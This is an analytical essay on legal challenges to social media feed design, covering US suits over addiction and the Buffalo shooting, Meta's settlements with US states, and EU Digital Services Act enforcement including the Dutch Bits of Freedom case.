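### The Buffalo shooting

On May 14, 2022, a white teenager shot and killed ten Black people and wounded three others at a supermarket in Buffalo, New York. Survivors and relatives sued Meta, Google, Reddit and other companies. They said the companies had designed their services to be addictive and that recommendation software had shown the shooter racist and violent material until he was ready to kill. He had described himself as an addict in his diary.

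In *Patterson v Meta Platforms, Inc* (2025), the plaintiffs conceded that the racist posts were protected speech and that Section 230 barred any claim based merely on publishing them. They instead sued the companies as makers of a defective product. A majority of the New York Appellate Division, Fourth Department, dismissed the claims because the harm depended on what the posts said. Justice Lindley wrote that nobody could plausibly allege that the killer would have murdered people after becoming addicted to cooking tutorials or cat videos.

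The plaintiffs asked the judges to follow *Anderson*. Lindley answered that under its logic a service could face a libel suit for every false post its software recommended. He added that following *Anderson* would not help the plaintiffs, because a feed that was the companies' own speech would have First Amendment protection under *Moody*. He called the result "Heads I Win, Tails You Lose" in the companies' favour and thought that Section 230 and the First Amendment both protected them.

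Lindley also adopted a version of the unavoidability argument. He wrote that with so much content online it is "virtually impossible" to display it without ranking it somehow, and that ranking is an editorial judgment. He is right that ranking is virtually unavoidable, but that doesn't make it an editorial judgment, since sorting by time is also a ranking and some judges see no message in it. His court and Davila's drew opposite conclusions from similar facts about engagement. The New York majority thought that choosing posts to maximise engagement took the feeds outside *Moody*'s exception for algorithms that respond solely to users, while Davila thought that the same goal conveyed no message.

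New York's highest court, the Court of Appeals, decided the case on November 23, 2026. *Social media firms not liable for the 2022 Buffalo mass shooting* (Peltz, 2026) reports that the court upheld the dismissal by four votes to three. But the court did not adopt Lindley's reasoning for the companies with the most elaborate feeds. According to *NY's Highest Court Says Social Media Services Aren't Liable for Buffalo Shooting* (Goldman, 2026), Meta, Google and Reddit won because the shooter's actions were too extraordinary to be a foreseeable result of their design decisions. That holding did not rely on Section 230. The claims against Discord, Twitch, Amazon and 4chan failed because the plaintiffs had never said what made those services addictive.

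The majority's opinion is six paragraphs long, and a footnote limits it to cases where the addictive features harmed somebody other than the plaintiff. Judge Caitlin Halligan, who supplied the fourth vote for the companies, agreed with the three dissenters that the plaintiffs had properly alleged that the companies designed addictive products. She had little doubt that young users could connect a platform's design with harm to their own mental health. So four of the seven judges were open to the theory behind the addiction suits.

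Halligan also doubted that an earlier New York decision protecting a publisher's "traditional editorial functions" does much to settle whether a modern feed performs such a function. New York's highest court has not decided whose speech a recommendation is.

In cases of violence, disputing causation may prove a stronger defence than either legal theory. Almost none of the millions of people who use these services commit murder, and the Buffalo gunman spent months planning. The causal chain in *Anderson* was much shorter, since a child saw a dare and copied it.

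### Why Keller doubts that reach is easier to regulate

The idea behind *Anderson*, that platforms should answer for what they choose to amplify but not for what users post, has spread well beyond courts. In *Amplification and Its Discontents*, Daphne Keller argues that this idea makes the problem look simpler than it is. Keller was a senior lawyer at Google until 2015 and acknowledges that her time there may have shaped her views.

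Keller's first objection is constitutional. A company may host a post and decline to spread it, but a government cannot treat limiting a post's spread as so different from banning it. In a case about cable channels with sexual material, which Congress had restricted but not prohibited, the Supreme Court held that a law burdening speech because of its content must meet the same strict test as a law banning it. Keller also cites an appeals court that would not let election officials restrict a web page's title more than its text, because the text is useless if nobody finds it. She notes that in one Facebook experiment, demoting posts that fact-checkers rated false cut their views by 80% on average, so a law requiring demotion would come fairly close to a ban.

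She also expects companies to suppress too much. Suppose that recommending a post earns a company one cent and that recommending an unlawful post costs it $10,000 on average. Recommending a post is profitable only if the chance that it is unlawful is below one in a million. Software can't establish with that much certainty that an accusation of police brutality is lawful, so the safe decision is to bury it, and the author may never know. Keller points to copyright law, where platforms can lose their protection if they ignore a complaint. Ecuador's government used false copyright complaints to get critical news reports taken down.

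Keller argues that if platforms can reliably recognise illegal posts, the law should make them delete those posts, not merely stop recommending them. If they cannot, a rule about amplification will catch lawful posts just as a rule about hosting would. One counterargument is that some material does little harm when a few people look it up but much more when software sends it to a million children. Keller takes this argument seriously, but says that lawmakers would have to define a new category of speech that people may publish but platforms may not promote, and that no American regulator has the capacity to run such a system.

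Keller thinks rules that ignore what posts say have better prospects. One such rule would slow the spread of any post after a certain number of shares. Others would come from privacy or competition law. California's SB 976 is a rule of this kind, since it limits the use of a minor's data whatever the posts are about. Keller's argument is strongest against suits like *Anderson*, where the complaint is that a company recommended one dangerous video. It is much weaker against suits over a feature that the plaintiffs would object to whatever the feed contained.

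### The Los Angeles verdict

In *K.G.M. v. Meta*, a young woman sued the companies behind Instagram, YouTube, TikTok and Snapchat, saying that she had become addicted to social media as a child and that this had damaged her mental health. TikTok and Snap settled, and a Los Angeles jury heard the case against Meta and Google.

Her theory was that the companies had designed their products carelessly and had not warned users of the danger. Infinite scroll loads more posts whenever the user nears the end, and autoplay starts the next video automatically. Both remove a moment in which a person might decide to stop. This theory is supposed to avoid Section 230 because it does not require anyone to show that a particular video was harmful, false or illegal.

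The plaintiff told the jury that she had started using YouTube at six and Instagram at nine. Meta argued that her difficulties had other causes, including her home life. The dispute was hard to settle because nobody can observe the same girl growing up without Instagram. General research is also mixed. Scientific American reports that some studies find an addictive effect roughly like that of gambling, with young people especially vulnerable, while others find that moderate users have higher well-being than people who use no social media. A civil jury can leave that debate unresolved, because it only has to decide whether the companies' carelessness probably contributed to one person's harm.

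In March 2026 the jury found both companies negligent in designing the features and failing to warn about them. It awarded $6 million, including punitive damages. Google's share was $1.8 million, according to Fortune (2026), which leaves $4.2 million, or 70%, for Meta. Thousands of similar claims are pending. If Meta lost 4,000 of them at $4.2 million each, it would owe almost $17 billion.

Meta asked the judge to throw out the verdict, arguing that Section 230 gave it a complete defence because the plaintiff was addicted to other people's posts and not to the platform (Law360, *Meta Says Section 230 Foils Social Media Addiction Verdict*). The judge refused in June, and Google lost its bid as well (Law360, *Meta, YouTube Lose Bid To Void $6M Addiction Verdict*). Meta is appealing. The verdict doesn't bind other courts, but an appeals court's ruling on Section 230 would matter to many of the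 other pending cases.

### Can a feature be judged apart from the posts?

Those who think curation can be avoided often begin with *Lemmon v. Snap* (2021). Snapchat had a filter that showed how fast a user was travelling, which allegedly encouraged young people to drive recklessly while filming themselves. The Ninth Circuit let a suit go ahead because Snap had made the filter, and its duty to design a safe product did not depend on what users posted. The judges added that nobody could sue Snap over other users' videos of speeding.

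The dissenters in the Appellate Division's *Patterson* ruling listed changes the social media companies could have made, including an end to the feed, no notifications at night, reminders of time spent, working parental controls and an easier way to delete an account. None of these changes requires anyone to review a post. The dissenters also reasoned that a platform's features resemble a product because they are the same for everybody, even though each person sees different posts.

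Meta replies that all these features are ways of publishing, and that a publisher cannot avoid deciding how many posts a feed contains or how long each post stays up. In its petition Meta compares autoplay to a television marathon, posts that vanish after 24 hours to a film's short run in cinemas, and notifications to advertising a new book. It adds that nobody could sue a newspaper for arranging its stories to sell more subscriptions. Autoplay also depends on the content of the videos to hook users, and would hook no one if they were blank.

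Meta's argument has the same gap as the strong version of the unavoidability argument. A company must choose some length for its feed, but that does not mean the law must allow every length. Similarly, a cinema must have some number of exits, and a fire code that sets the number does not regulate films. A rule against showing two films in a row would be harder to defend. Infinite scroll falls between these cases because ending it would change both how the feed works and how much people watch.

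People disagree partly because some test whether the company could fix the feature without looking at any post, while others test whether the feature would do harm regardless of what the posts contained.

| Feature | Could the company change it without reviewing posts? | Would it do harm whatever the posts said? |
|---|---|---|
| Snapchat's speed filter | Yes | Yes, by encouraging fast driving |
| Notifications at night | Yes | Often, because they interrupt sleep |
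| Infinite scroll and autoplay | Yes | Only if the posts are engaging enough to keep people watching |
| Recommending a dangerous challenge | No | No |

Infinite scroll passes the first test but not quite the second. Even the *Patterson* dissenters admitted that claims about endless feeds and autoplay "at least tangentially" involve other people's content, so the kind of harm should matter. If a girl loses sleep because a feed never ends, it makes little difference whether she was watching cats or football. If she develops an eating disorder after seeing hundreds of posts about thinness, the posts' content is part of the cause, and a suit over infinite scroll starts to resemble a suit over the posts. A court could tell jurors to award damages only for the first kind of harm, though they may find the two hard to separate in a case of depression.

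Design affects speech even if it is distinct from content. If a teenager's feed stops after 20 posts, the author of the twenty-first loses a reader, and the rule that picks the first 20 matters more. But the limit applies to authors regardless of their opinions, so it is closer to California's rules on data than to Texas's rules on viewpoint.

A jury verdict gives companies less precise guidance than a statute that sets a numerical limit. Nobody can tell from the Los Angeles award how many videos may play in a row before a company is negligent. Companies might respond by dropping autoplay for minors, which the plaintiffs would welcome, or by cutting back on features that nobody has complained about.

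### Nevada's case and Meta's petition

Nevada sued Meta in state court in 2024, filing separate complaints over Instagram, Facebook and Messenger. The state alleged that Meta had designed endless scroll, autoplay, disappearing posts, notifications and the display of likes to addict young users. The claims included negligence, defective design, failure to warn and deceptive practices. Meta asked the courts to dismiss the cases, and the Nevada Supreme Court refused on April 24, 2026.

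The Nevada court relied on its own 2025 decision in a similar case against TikTok. In that case, the court held that Section 230 does not protect content-neutral design features, even if they interact with other people's posts, and that such features are not expressive enough for First Amendment protection. Meta told the US Supreme Court that "both cannot be right". It argued that the Nevada judges denied the features Section 230 protection because they are Meta's own editorial choices, and First Amendment protection because they are merely Meta's own choices.

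| Court | Subject | Does Section 230 protect it? | Does the First Amendment protect it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Third Circuit, *Anderson* | A recommended video | No | TikTok did not ask |
| New York Appellate Division, *Patterson* | Recommended posts | Yes | Yes |
| Nevada Supreme Court | Endless scroll, autoplay and similar features | No | No |

The Nevada court's position is less contradictory than Meta says. A company can do something itself without expressing anything. If Instagram's app overheated phones, the fault would be Meta's own and would express nothing, so neither defence would apply. It is harder to say whether autoplay belongs in the same category. Notifications probably come closest, at least when the complaint is about their timing rather than their content. Like counts fit poorly because they communicate a fact.

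Meta also attacks Nevada's definition of addiction. The state alleged that the features led some young people to spend more time on Instagram than they otherwise would, but a good serial novel also keeps people reading longer. Nevada's best answer is that the extra time is only how the harm came about, and that its claim concerns children whose sleep and health suffered. Meta says that American law has no historical exception for speech that people find too hard to stop reading or watching.

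In May, the Supreme Court had already declined to hear Meta's challenge to a similar suit by Vermont, but that dispute was about whether Vermont's courts had jurisdiction (Insurance Journal, *US Supreme Court Denies Meta's Challenge to Vermont Social Media Addiction Lawsuit*, 2026). The Nevada petition raises both Section 230 and the First Amendment. Meta counts eight appeals courts and state courts on its side of the Section 230 question and four against.

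About two weeks after Meta's August 10 deadline for filing the petition, the company settled with a group of states that included Nevada (Minnesota Attorney General's Office, 2026). A settlement usually leaves the Supreme Court nothing to decide, so the petition may well have lapsed, but its status in early December is unclear.

### New Mexico and the states' trial

New Mexico accused Meta of endangering children and breaking the state's consumer protection law, and in March 2026 a jury imposed a $375 million penalty. In August a judge added $567 million after finding that Meta was a public nuisance, according to Raw Story's *Meta branded 'public nuisance' and bludgeoned with 'historic' $567 million judgment* (2026). Public nuisance is an old legal claim against conduct that harms a community as a whole. Meta is challenging both judgments.

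Most other states had jointly sued Meta in federal court in Oakland, California, in 2023, alleging that it had designed Instagram and Facebook to drive excessive use by children and had misled the public about the risks. The claim about misleading the public is the easiest to reconcile with both defences. It concerns Meta's own statements, so Section 230 offers Meta little help, and the First Amendment protects companies much less when they deceive their customers.

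Meta tried to stop the trial at the last minute by appealing under Section 230. On August 10 the Ninth Circuit dismissed the appeal, holding that at this stage the statute can provide a defence to liability but not immunity from a lawsuit, according to Law360's *Meta Loses Appeal Days Before Social Media Trial Begins*. New York's Appellate Division had taken the opposite view, that judges should end such cases early because years of litigation would defeat the statute's purpose. A company facing one trial and possibly thousands more has a strong reason to settle, even if it expects to win on appeal.

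The trial opened on August 18 and ended in a settlement on August 26, without a verdict. *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial* (Ortutay and Chan, 2026) reports that the deal covered 47 states. *Meta agrees to court-enforced limits on teen social media use* (JURIST, 2026) puts the payments at up to $17.1 billion, with more than $1 billion going separately to Texas. *Judge Approves $17B Settlement In Meta Social Media Addiction MDL* (Mealey's, 2026) reports that the judge approved the main agreement the same day. Meta did not admit wrongdoing.

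Meta said it would release about $5.3 billion of the settlement only if YouTube and TikTok adopt similar safety features and pay the same amount between them, according to The Korea Times' *Meta reaches $17 bil. settlement with states in landmark trial* (2026). Meta has an obvious commercial reason for the condition, since teenagers who reach their time limit on Instagram can open TikTok.

The settlement changes the design of Facebook and Instagram for users under 18 in the participating states. The Nevada Independent reports that teenagers will not be able to use the apps at night, during school or for more than two hours a day, and will see a notice after scrolling for 15 minutes. They will be able to choose a chronological feed, and Meta will limit their view of the likes on their own posts. An independent auditor will check how Meta carries out the settlement.

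Some of these terms go further than states have managed by legislation. The Ninth Circuit had blocked California's rule on like counts, but Meta has now agreed to limit them. A company can consent to restrictions that a court might have struck down. The time cap affects people whose posts teenagers would have seen in a third hour just as a cap imposed by a legislature would, and those people had no part in the negotiations.

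The federal court in Oakland had ruled on both defences before the trial. According to the dissenters in the Appellate Division's *Patterson* ruling, it held in 2023 that neither Section 230 nor the First Amendment barred product liability claims over addictive design. In 2024 it largely refused to dismiss the states' suit, according to the California Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Bonta Celebrates Yet Another Court Order* (2026). The settlement ended the states' case before an appeals court could review those rulings. The suits by individuals and school districts continue, according to EPIC's *Meta Reaches $18 Billion Settlement with States over Youth Social Media Harms* (2026), and Meta's appeal in *K.G.M.* could give a higher court its next chance to rule on the defences.

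## The European Union's rules on feed design and the Dutch case against Meta

American courts keep asking whether a feed is the company's speech because the answer affects whether state laws survive and whether injured users can sue. The European Union regulates feeds without settling that question first. Its main statute on online services, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Services Act* (2022), imposes duties on companies because of the effects their services can have on users and public life. In October 2025 a judge in Amsterdam relied on the Act to order changes to Facebook and Instagram for Dutch users.

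The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights protects companies' freedom of expression and freedom to run a business, and Meta could argue that a rule about feeds limits either one. Judges would then ask whether the limit was proportionate to a legitimate aim, and would also weigh users' freedom to receive information. Showing that a feed is expressive would help Meta, but it would matter less than it can in the United States.

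The Act also gives companies a weaker version of Section 230's protection. A company is not liable for a user's illegal post unless it knows about the post and fails to act quickly. The duties on design are separate, so a company can break them without hosting anything illegal.

### What the Act requires

| Article | Who must comply | Duty |
|---|---|---|
| 14 | All online intermediaries | Explain the rules for users' posts, and enforce them with due regard to users' fundamental rights |
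| 25 | Online platforms, except small firms | Do not design screens that deceive or manipulate users |
| 27 | Online platforms, except small firms | Disclose the main parameters of ranking, and make any choice of feed easy to reach |
| 34 and 35 | Very large platforms | Assess systemic risks every year and reduce them |
| 38 | Very large platforms | Offer at least one version of each feed that does not rely on profiling |

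A platform is "very large" if it has at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population.

Article 14 lets companies write their own rules but requires them to enforce those rules diligently, objectively and proportionately. If Facebook deletes a European's post, she can therefore argue, as an American cannot, that the company applied its rule without proper regard for her freedom of expression. PragerU might have done better with that argument, since it would not have had to show that YouTube was a public square.

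Article 25 covers what designers call dark patterns, which are screens that lead people into choices they did not intend. It also forbids designs that "materially" distort or impair a user's ability to decide freely. The qualifier "materially" allows ordinary persuasion, so Carolyn's cafeteria would probably be allowed.

Under Article 27, a platform must tell users which criteria matter most in ranking and why. It does not have to publish the weights, so X's release of its code in August 2026 went beyond what the article requires. If a platform offers several versions of a feed, users must be able to select and change their preferred one at any time from the part of the screen where the posts appear.

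In Article 38, profiling means using someone's personal data to evaluate or predict things about them, such as their interests. A newest-first feed and a list of the country's most-liked posts both avoid it. The company still chooses which of these to offer in place of a personalised feed, and so which authors benefit.

Articles 34 and 35 are much broader. Very large platforms must look for risks to fundamental rights, elections, "civic discourse", public health, minors and users' mental well-being, among other things, and consider how their recommendation software contributes to those risks. They must then take reasonable and proportionate measures to reduce them, which can include redesigning the feed.

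### A setting that kept resetting

Facebook and Instagram already offered a feed without profiling when the Dutch case began. Bits of Freedom (2025), the digital rights group that sued Meta, complained that the company had hidden this feed behind a logo and that people who chose it lost direct access to their private messages. The profiled feed also came back whenever someone closed and reopened the app or moved to another section.

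Someone who opens Instagram eight times a day would have had to make the same choice about 2,900 times a year, and most people would give up long before that. Meta could therefore truthfully say that users had a choice, even though almost nobody could stick to it.

In April 2025 Bits of Freedom and other European groups complained to Ireland's media regulator, which supervises Meta because the company's European headquarters are in Dublin. Meta refused Bits of Freedom's demands and talks failed (Golunova, 2025, *Dutch court orders Meta to ensure Dutch users' right*). In September, with a Dutch parliamentary election due on 29 October, Bits of Freedom went to the Amsterdam District Court under a fast procedure for urgent cases.

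The judge ruled on 2 October that Meta had broken the Act. Fabbri (2026), in *Ineffective by design*, translates the main passages. The judge reasoned that choosing a feed without profiling takes a deliberate act, and that a user who moves from the home page to the video section has not made "a deliberate choice to undo that selection". The judge also reasoned that making people choose repeatedly causes "choice fatigue", which infringes their autonomy and so conflicts with Article 25 as well as Article 27.

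Autonomy mattered to the judge because people need to control how they receive information in order to exercise their freedom to gather it, and the judge called that freedom essential to a democratic process such as an election. This reasoning applies whether or not Meta favours a party or tries to sway the vote, so a reset that sends everyone back to a feed the company controls is objectionable even if that feed is balanced.

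Meta had to preserve each user's choice and make the option easy to find where it was not already. The judge set a penalty of €100,000 for each day Meta failed to comply, up to €5 million.

Meta had argued that any order should lapse after the election, and that the changes would take six to twelve months. Fabbri concludes that the company did not intend to comply. The two arguments don't strictly contradict each other, because a company may need more time and also think the urgency will pass. But if the judge had accepted both, Meta would never have had to change anything.

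### The appeal

On 28 October, the day before the vote, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal (2025) suspended the order until the end of the year. Meta had said that the changes affected the core of its systems and needed testing, as well as approval from Apple and Google. The judges thought a quicker, temporary fix would save little time and carry more risk. They added that the duty applies outside elections too. The election that had made the case urgent was therefore held with the old design still in place.

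Meta changed the apps on 6 January 2026, but about 4% of users were not due to get the new version until mid-March. If that delay counts as partial non-compliance, daily penalties would have reached the original cap on 19 February. Bits of Freedom was still arguing with Meta in August about whether the company had met the deadlines.

Meta withdrew its substantive objections one working day before the appeal hearing, according to Bits of Freedom (2026). It still disagreed with the finding that it had broken the law but said it would contest that in fuller proceedings. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal's ruling of 10 March, *Meta Ireland vs Bits of Freedom* (2026), therefore dealt mostly with urgency and money. It upheld the order and doubled the cap to €10 million, though Bits of Freedom had wanted €100 million.

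The judges also gave the clearest statement of what was at stake, writing that the group's claims served users' freedom to gather information, which is part of freedom of expression. They did not ask in either judgment whether Meta expresses anything by ordering posts, and did not need to, because the case was about Meta's power over what other people could easily see. A court can treat a design as power over speech whether or not the design is itself speech, which is a simpler approach than either Hinkle or Davila took.

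In California, the companies relied on the same freedom to challenge the limits on feeds for minors. The two positions are compatible, because California's law can prevent minors from getting the personalised feed, while the Dutch order leaves both feeds available and requires Meta to preserve the user's choice between them.

The ruling is provisional and covers only the Netherlands. Meta has taken the case to the Dutch Supreme Court, which checks whether the lower courts applied the law correctly but does not re-examine the facts. Fabbri quotes Meta telling the press that the matter is for European regulators and "not for courts in individual countries". According to a Dutch government memo in Officiële bekendmakingen, the state's official publications, the final interpretation belongs to the EU's Court of Justice, but national rulings play an important part in reaching it. *What a Dutch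 Court Ruling Against Meta Signals for Private DSA Enforcement* (Jahangir, 2025) describes the case as one of the first in Europe in which a private party enforced key parts of the Act.

Checking Meta's compliance was harder than winning the case. In *Vanaf nu is de keuze aan jou, niet aan Meta* (2026), Bits of Freedom describes months of testing the apps. Meta released the changes in stages and often showed different groups of users different versions of a screen, so the testers could not tell whether an odd result was an experiment, a bug or a breach. By late August the group thought Meta was complying with every order.

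The number of Dutch users who have switched is unknown. Fabbri reports that in August 2025 the European Commission, which enforces the Act against very large platforms, invited bids for research into how often people use such controls. Few people use custom feeds on Bluesky, which suggests the Dutch number is modest. But people who want the newest-first feed can now keep it, and Meta can no longer infer from the daily reset that everyone prefers Meta's own feed.

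### The Commission's cases against X, TikTok and Meta

The Commission usually begins with a preliminary finding, which is similar to a charge that the company can answer. It can then declare a breach and fine the company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover, or accept binding promises from the company.

| Date | Company | Design at issue | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Meta | Confusing steps for reporting illegal posts | Preliminary finding |
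| December 2025 | X | Blue checkmark sold as verification | Fine of €120 million, which also covered failures on advertising records and researchers' access to data |
| February 2026 | TikTok | Infinite scroll, autoplay, notifications and personalised recommendations | Preliminary finding |
| July 2026 | Meta | Addictive features of Facebook and Instagram, including personalised recommendations | Preliminary finding |
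| November 2026 | TikTok | Repeated recommendation of similar videos | Preliminary finding |

The fine on X was the first under the Act, according to Computer Weekly's *TikTok's addictive design breaches EU law*. The Commission objected that anyone could pay for a checkmark that users took to mean X had verified the account. This was a straightforward application of Article 25, since a badge can deceive people whatever the account holder posts. In January 2026 the Commission widened an older investigation of X to cover its switch to Grok-based recommendations.

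In February 2026, the European Commission preliminarily found that TikTok had not properly assessed how its features could harm users' physical and mental well-being (*Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach*, 2026). The Commission thought that constantly rewarding people with new videos could put them on "autopilot". It considered TikTok's existing safeguards inadequate because users can easily dismiss the time reminders, and parents need time and skill to set up the controls. According to SCL's *European Commission says TikTok’s addictive design breaches DSA*, the Commission wanted TikTok to disable infinite scroll, add effective breaks and adapt its recommendations.

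These are much the same features that the Los Angeles jury considered, but the Commission has less to prove. It must show only that a company failed to assess a foreseeable risk or to take reasonable steps against it, and need not link a feature to one person's illness. It can therefore act before anyone can trace an injury to a feature, and on weaker evidence of harm.

*The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that TikTok called the February findings "categorically false and entirely meritless". The size of the possible fine helps explain the strong response. ByteDance, TikTok's parent company, reportedly hoped for revenue of up to $186 billion in 2025, and a fine of 6% of that would be about $11 billion. NL Times' *Addictive design* (2026) reports that Meta must also change key features or risk a fine in the billions.

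The November finding concerns what the Commission calls the rabbit hole effect. TikTok's software treats watching and liking as signs of interest and shows users more of the same, so someone who spends time on videos about weight loss may be shown many more in a row. Isola (2026), in *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?*, explains that the Commission faulted both how TikTok assessed this risk and what it did about it. Euronews' *EU tells TikTok to change 'harmful' feed over 'rabbit hole effect'* (2026) quotes the company calling the findings "fundamentally inaccurate".

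The Commission's findings against TikTok and Meta about their feeds were all still preliminary in November 2026, and the companies can challenge any final decision in the EU's courts. So far the Dutch judges have changed more feeds than the Commission has. Fabbri suggests that the Commission prefers to let companies propose new designs because they could easily attack the Commission's own designs on technical grounds.

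### The charge of censorship

Article 34 is the part of the Act most open to the complaint that officials can use it to steer lawful speech. Its term "civic discourse" is vague, and a legal post may add to a risk. A company that fears a fine of 6% of turnover has a reason to demote such posts before anyone tells it to. The people who wrote them would struggle to blame the government, because no official would have mentioned their posts. Keller made a similar point about American proposals to penalise amplification.

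The critics can point to a letter that Thierry Breton, then the commissioner in charge of the Act, published in August 2024. It reminded Elon Musk of his duty to reduce the spread of harmful content, and it came out hours before Musk interviewed Donald Trump live on X. The Commission said that Breton had not cleared the letter with its president. Still, a warning timed to a candidate's interview is hard to read as a neutral remark about software.

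American objections became official policy after Trump returned to the presidency in 2025. His administration has called European enforcement censorship and threatened tariffs over it. In December 2025, weeks after the fine on X, the State Department announced visa bans on Breton and four campaigners, including the head of the Center for Countering Digital Hate, which had studied Community Notes. The department accused them of pressing American platforms to suppress opinions. The bans are an awkward defence of free speech because the campaigners were exercising theirs when they criticised companies.

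The Commission replies that the Act regulates companies' systems and does not tell them which lawful opinions to remove. Other laws define what is illegal, and Article 34 lists harm to freedom of expression among the risks that platforms must assess. Stokel-Walker quotes Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner now responsible, as saying the Act "makes platforms responsible for the effects they can have on their users".

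The reply is persuasive for most of the cases in the table. Infinite scroll works the same way whatever opinions the posts express, and a misleading checkmark is misleading whichever account displays it. The rabbit hole case is harder because the Commission is worried about videos on particular subjects, such as sadness and body image, and nearly all of these videos are lawful.

TikTok could answer that worry in two ways. It could limit any one topic to three of every ten videos, which would treat a viewer absorbed in cycling the same as one absorbed in dieting. Or it could train software to recognise sad videos and show fewer of them, which would probably also bury a widow's account of her grief and a clinic's advice on depression. The first is close to the content-neutral rules that Keller prefers. Under the second, the state's concern about a subject would reduce the audience for everyone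 who discusses it. If the Commission accepted only the second, its critics would have a good case.

Political pressure may also weaken enforcement. Jahangir describes the Commission as cautious under American pressure. Fabbri doubts that this pressure fully explains the caution, since the EU has imposed large fines on Apple and Meta under a separate competition law. Fabbri also points to the regulator's limited technical knowledge. Still, if officials can enforce the rules on feeds less strictly for diplomatic reasons, users have some reason to want rights they can enforce themselves, as the Dutch group did against Meta.

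### Monteiro's objection

Monteiro worries that rules like these leave companies with too much power, while Washington worries about the power they give officials. Monteiro calls the European approach "platform responsibility" and argues that it addresses how platforms govern but ignores who governs.

The risk duties illustrate the complaint because they leave the decisions to the platform. TikTok's staff identify the risks of its feed and choose the remedies, and if the Commission finds the assessment inadequate, TikTok writes the next one. If Meta had changed its default setting for political content under these rules, it would have had to consider the risks and take users' rights seriously, but users would still have had no vote. Article 14 likewise lets Meta write its own rules and requires it to apply them with care.

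Monteiro traces the problem to a style of regulation in which the state sets goals and companies work out how to meet them. This needs someone outside the company to set the goals, but Monteiro argues that in the United States the First Amendment prevents the state from setting goals that would really constrain platforms, so the companies would end up setting them too. This argument has less force in Europe, where legislators have named the goals, however loosely, and can punish companies that ignore them, though Monteiro's point about who governs applies in both places.

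Bits of Freedom's victory partly answers both objections. Articles 27 and 38 do not regulate the content of posts, so they give officials little power to influence speech. They also let each user, rather than the company, choose between feeds. But the choice is limited because Meta builds both feeds and nobody can add a third, whereas Bluesky's users can add their own. Meta also decides how convenient each feed is. Bits of Freedom complained in court that choosing the feed without profiling removed useful functions from the apps, but the appeal judges set the point aside because the group had not attached a claim to it.
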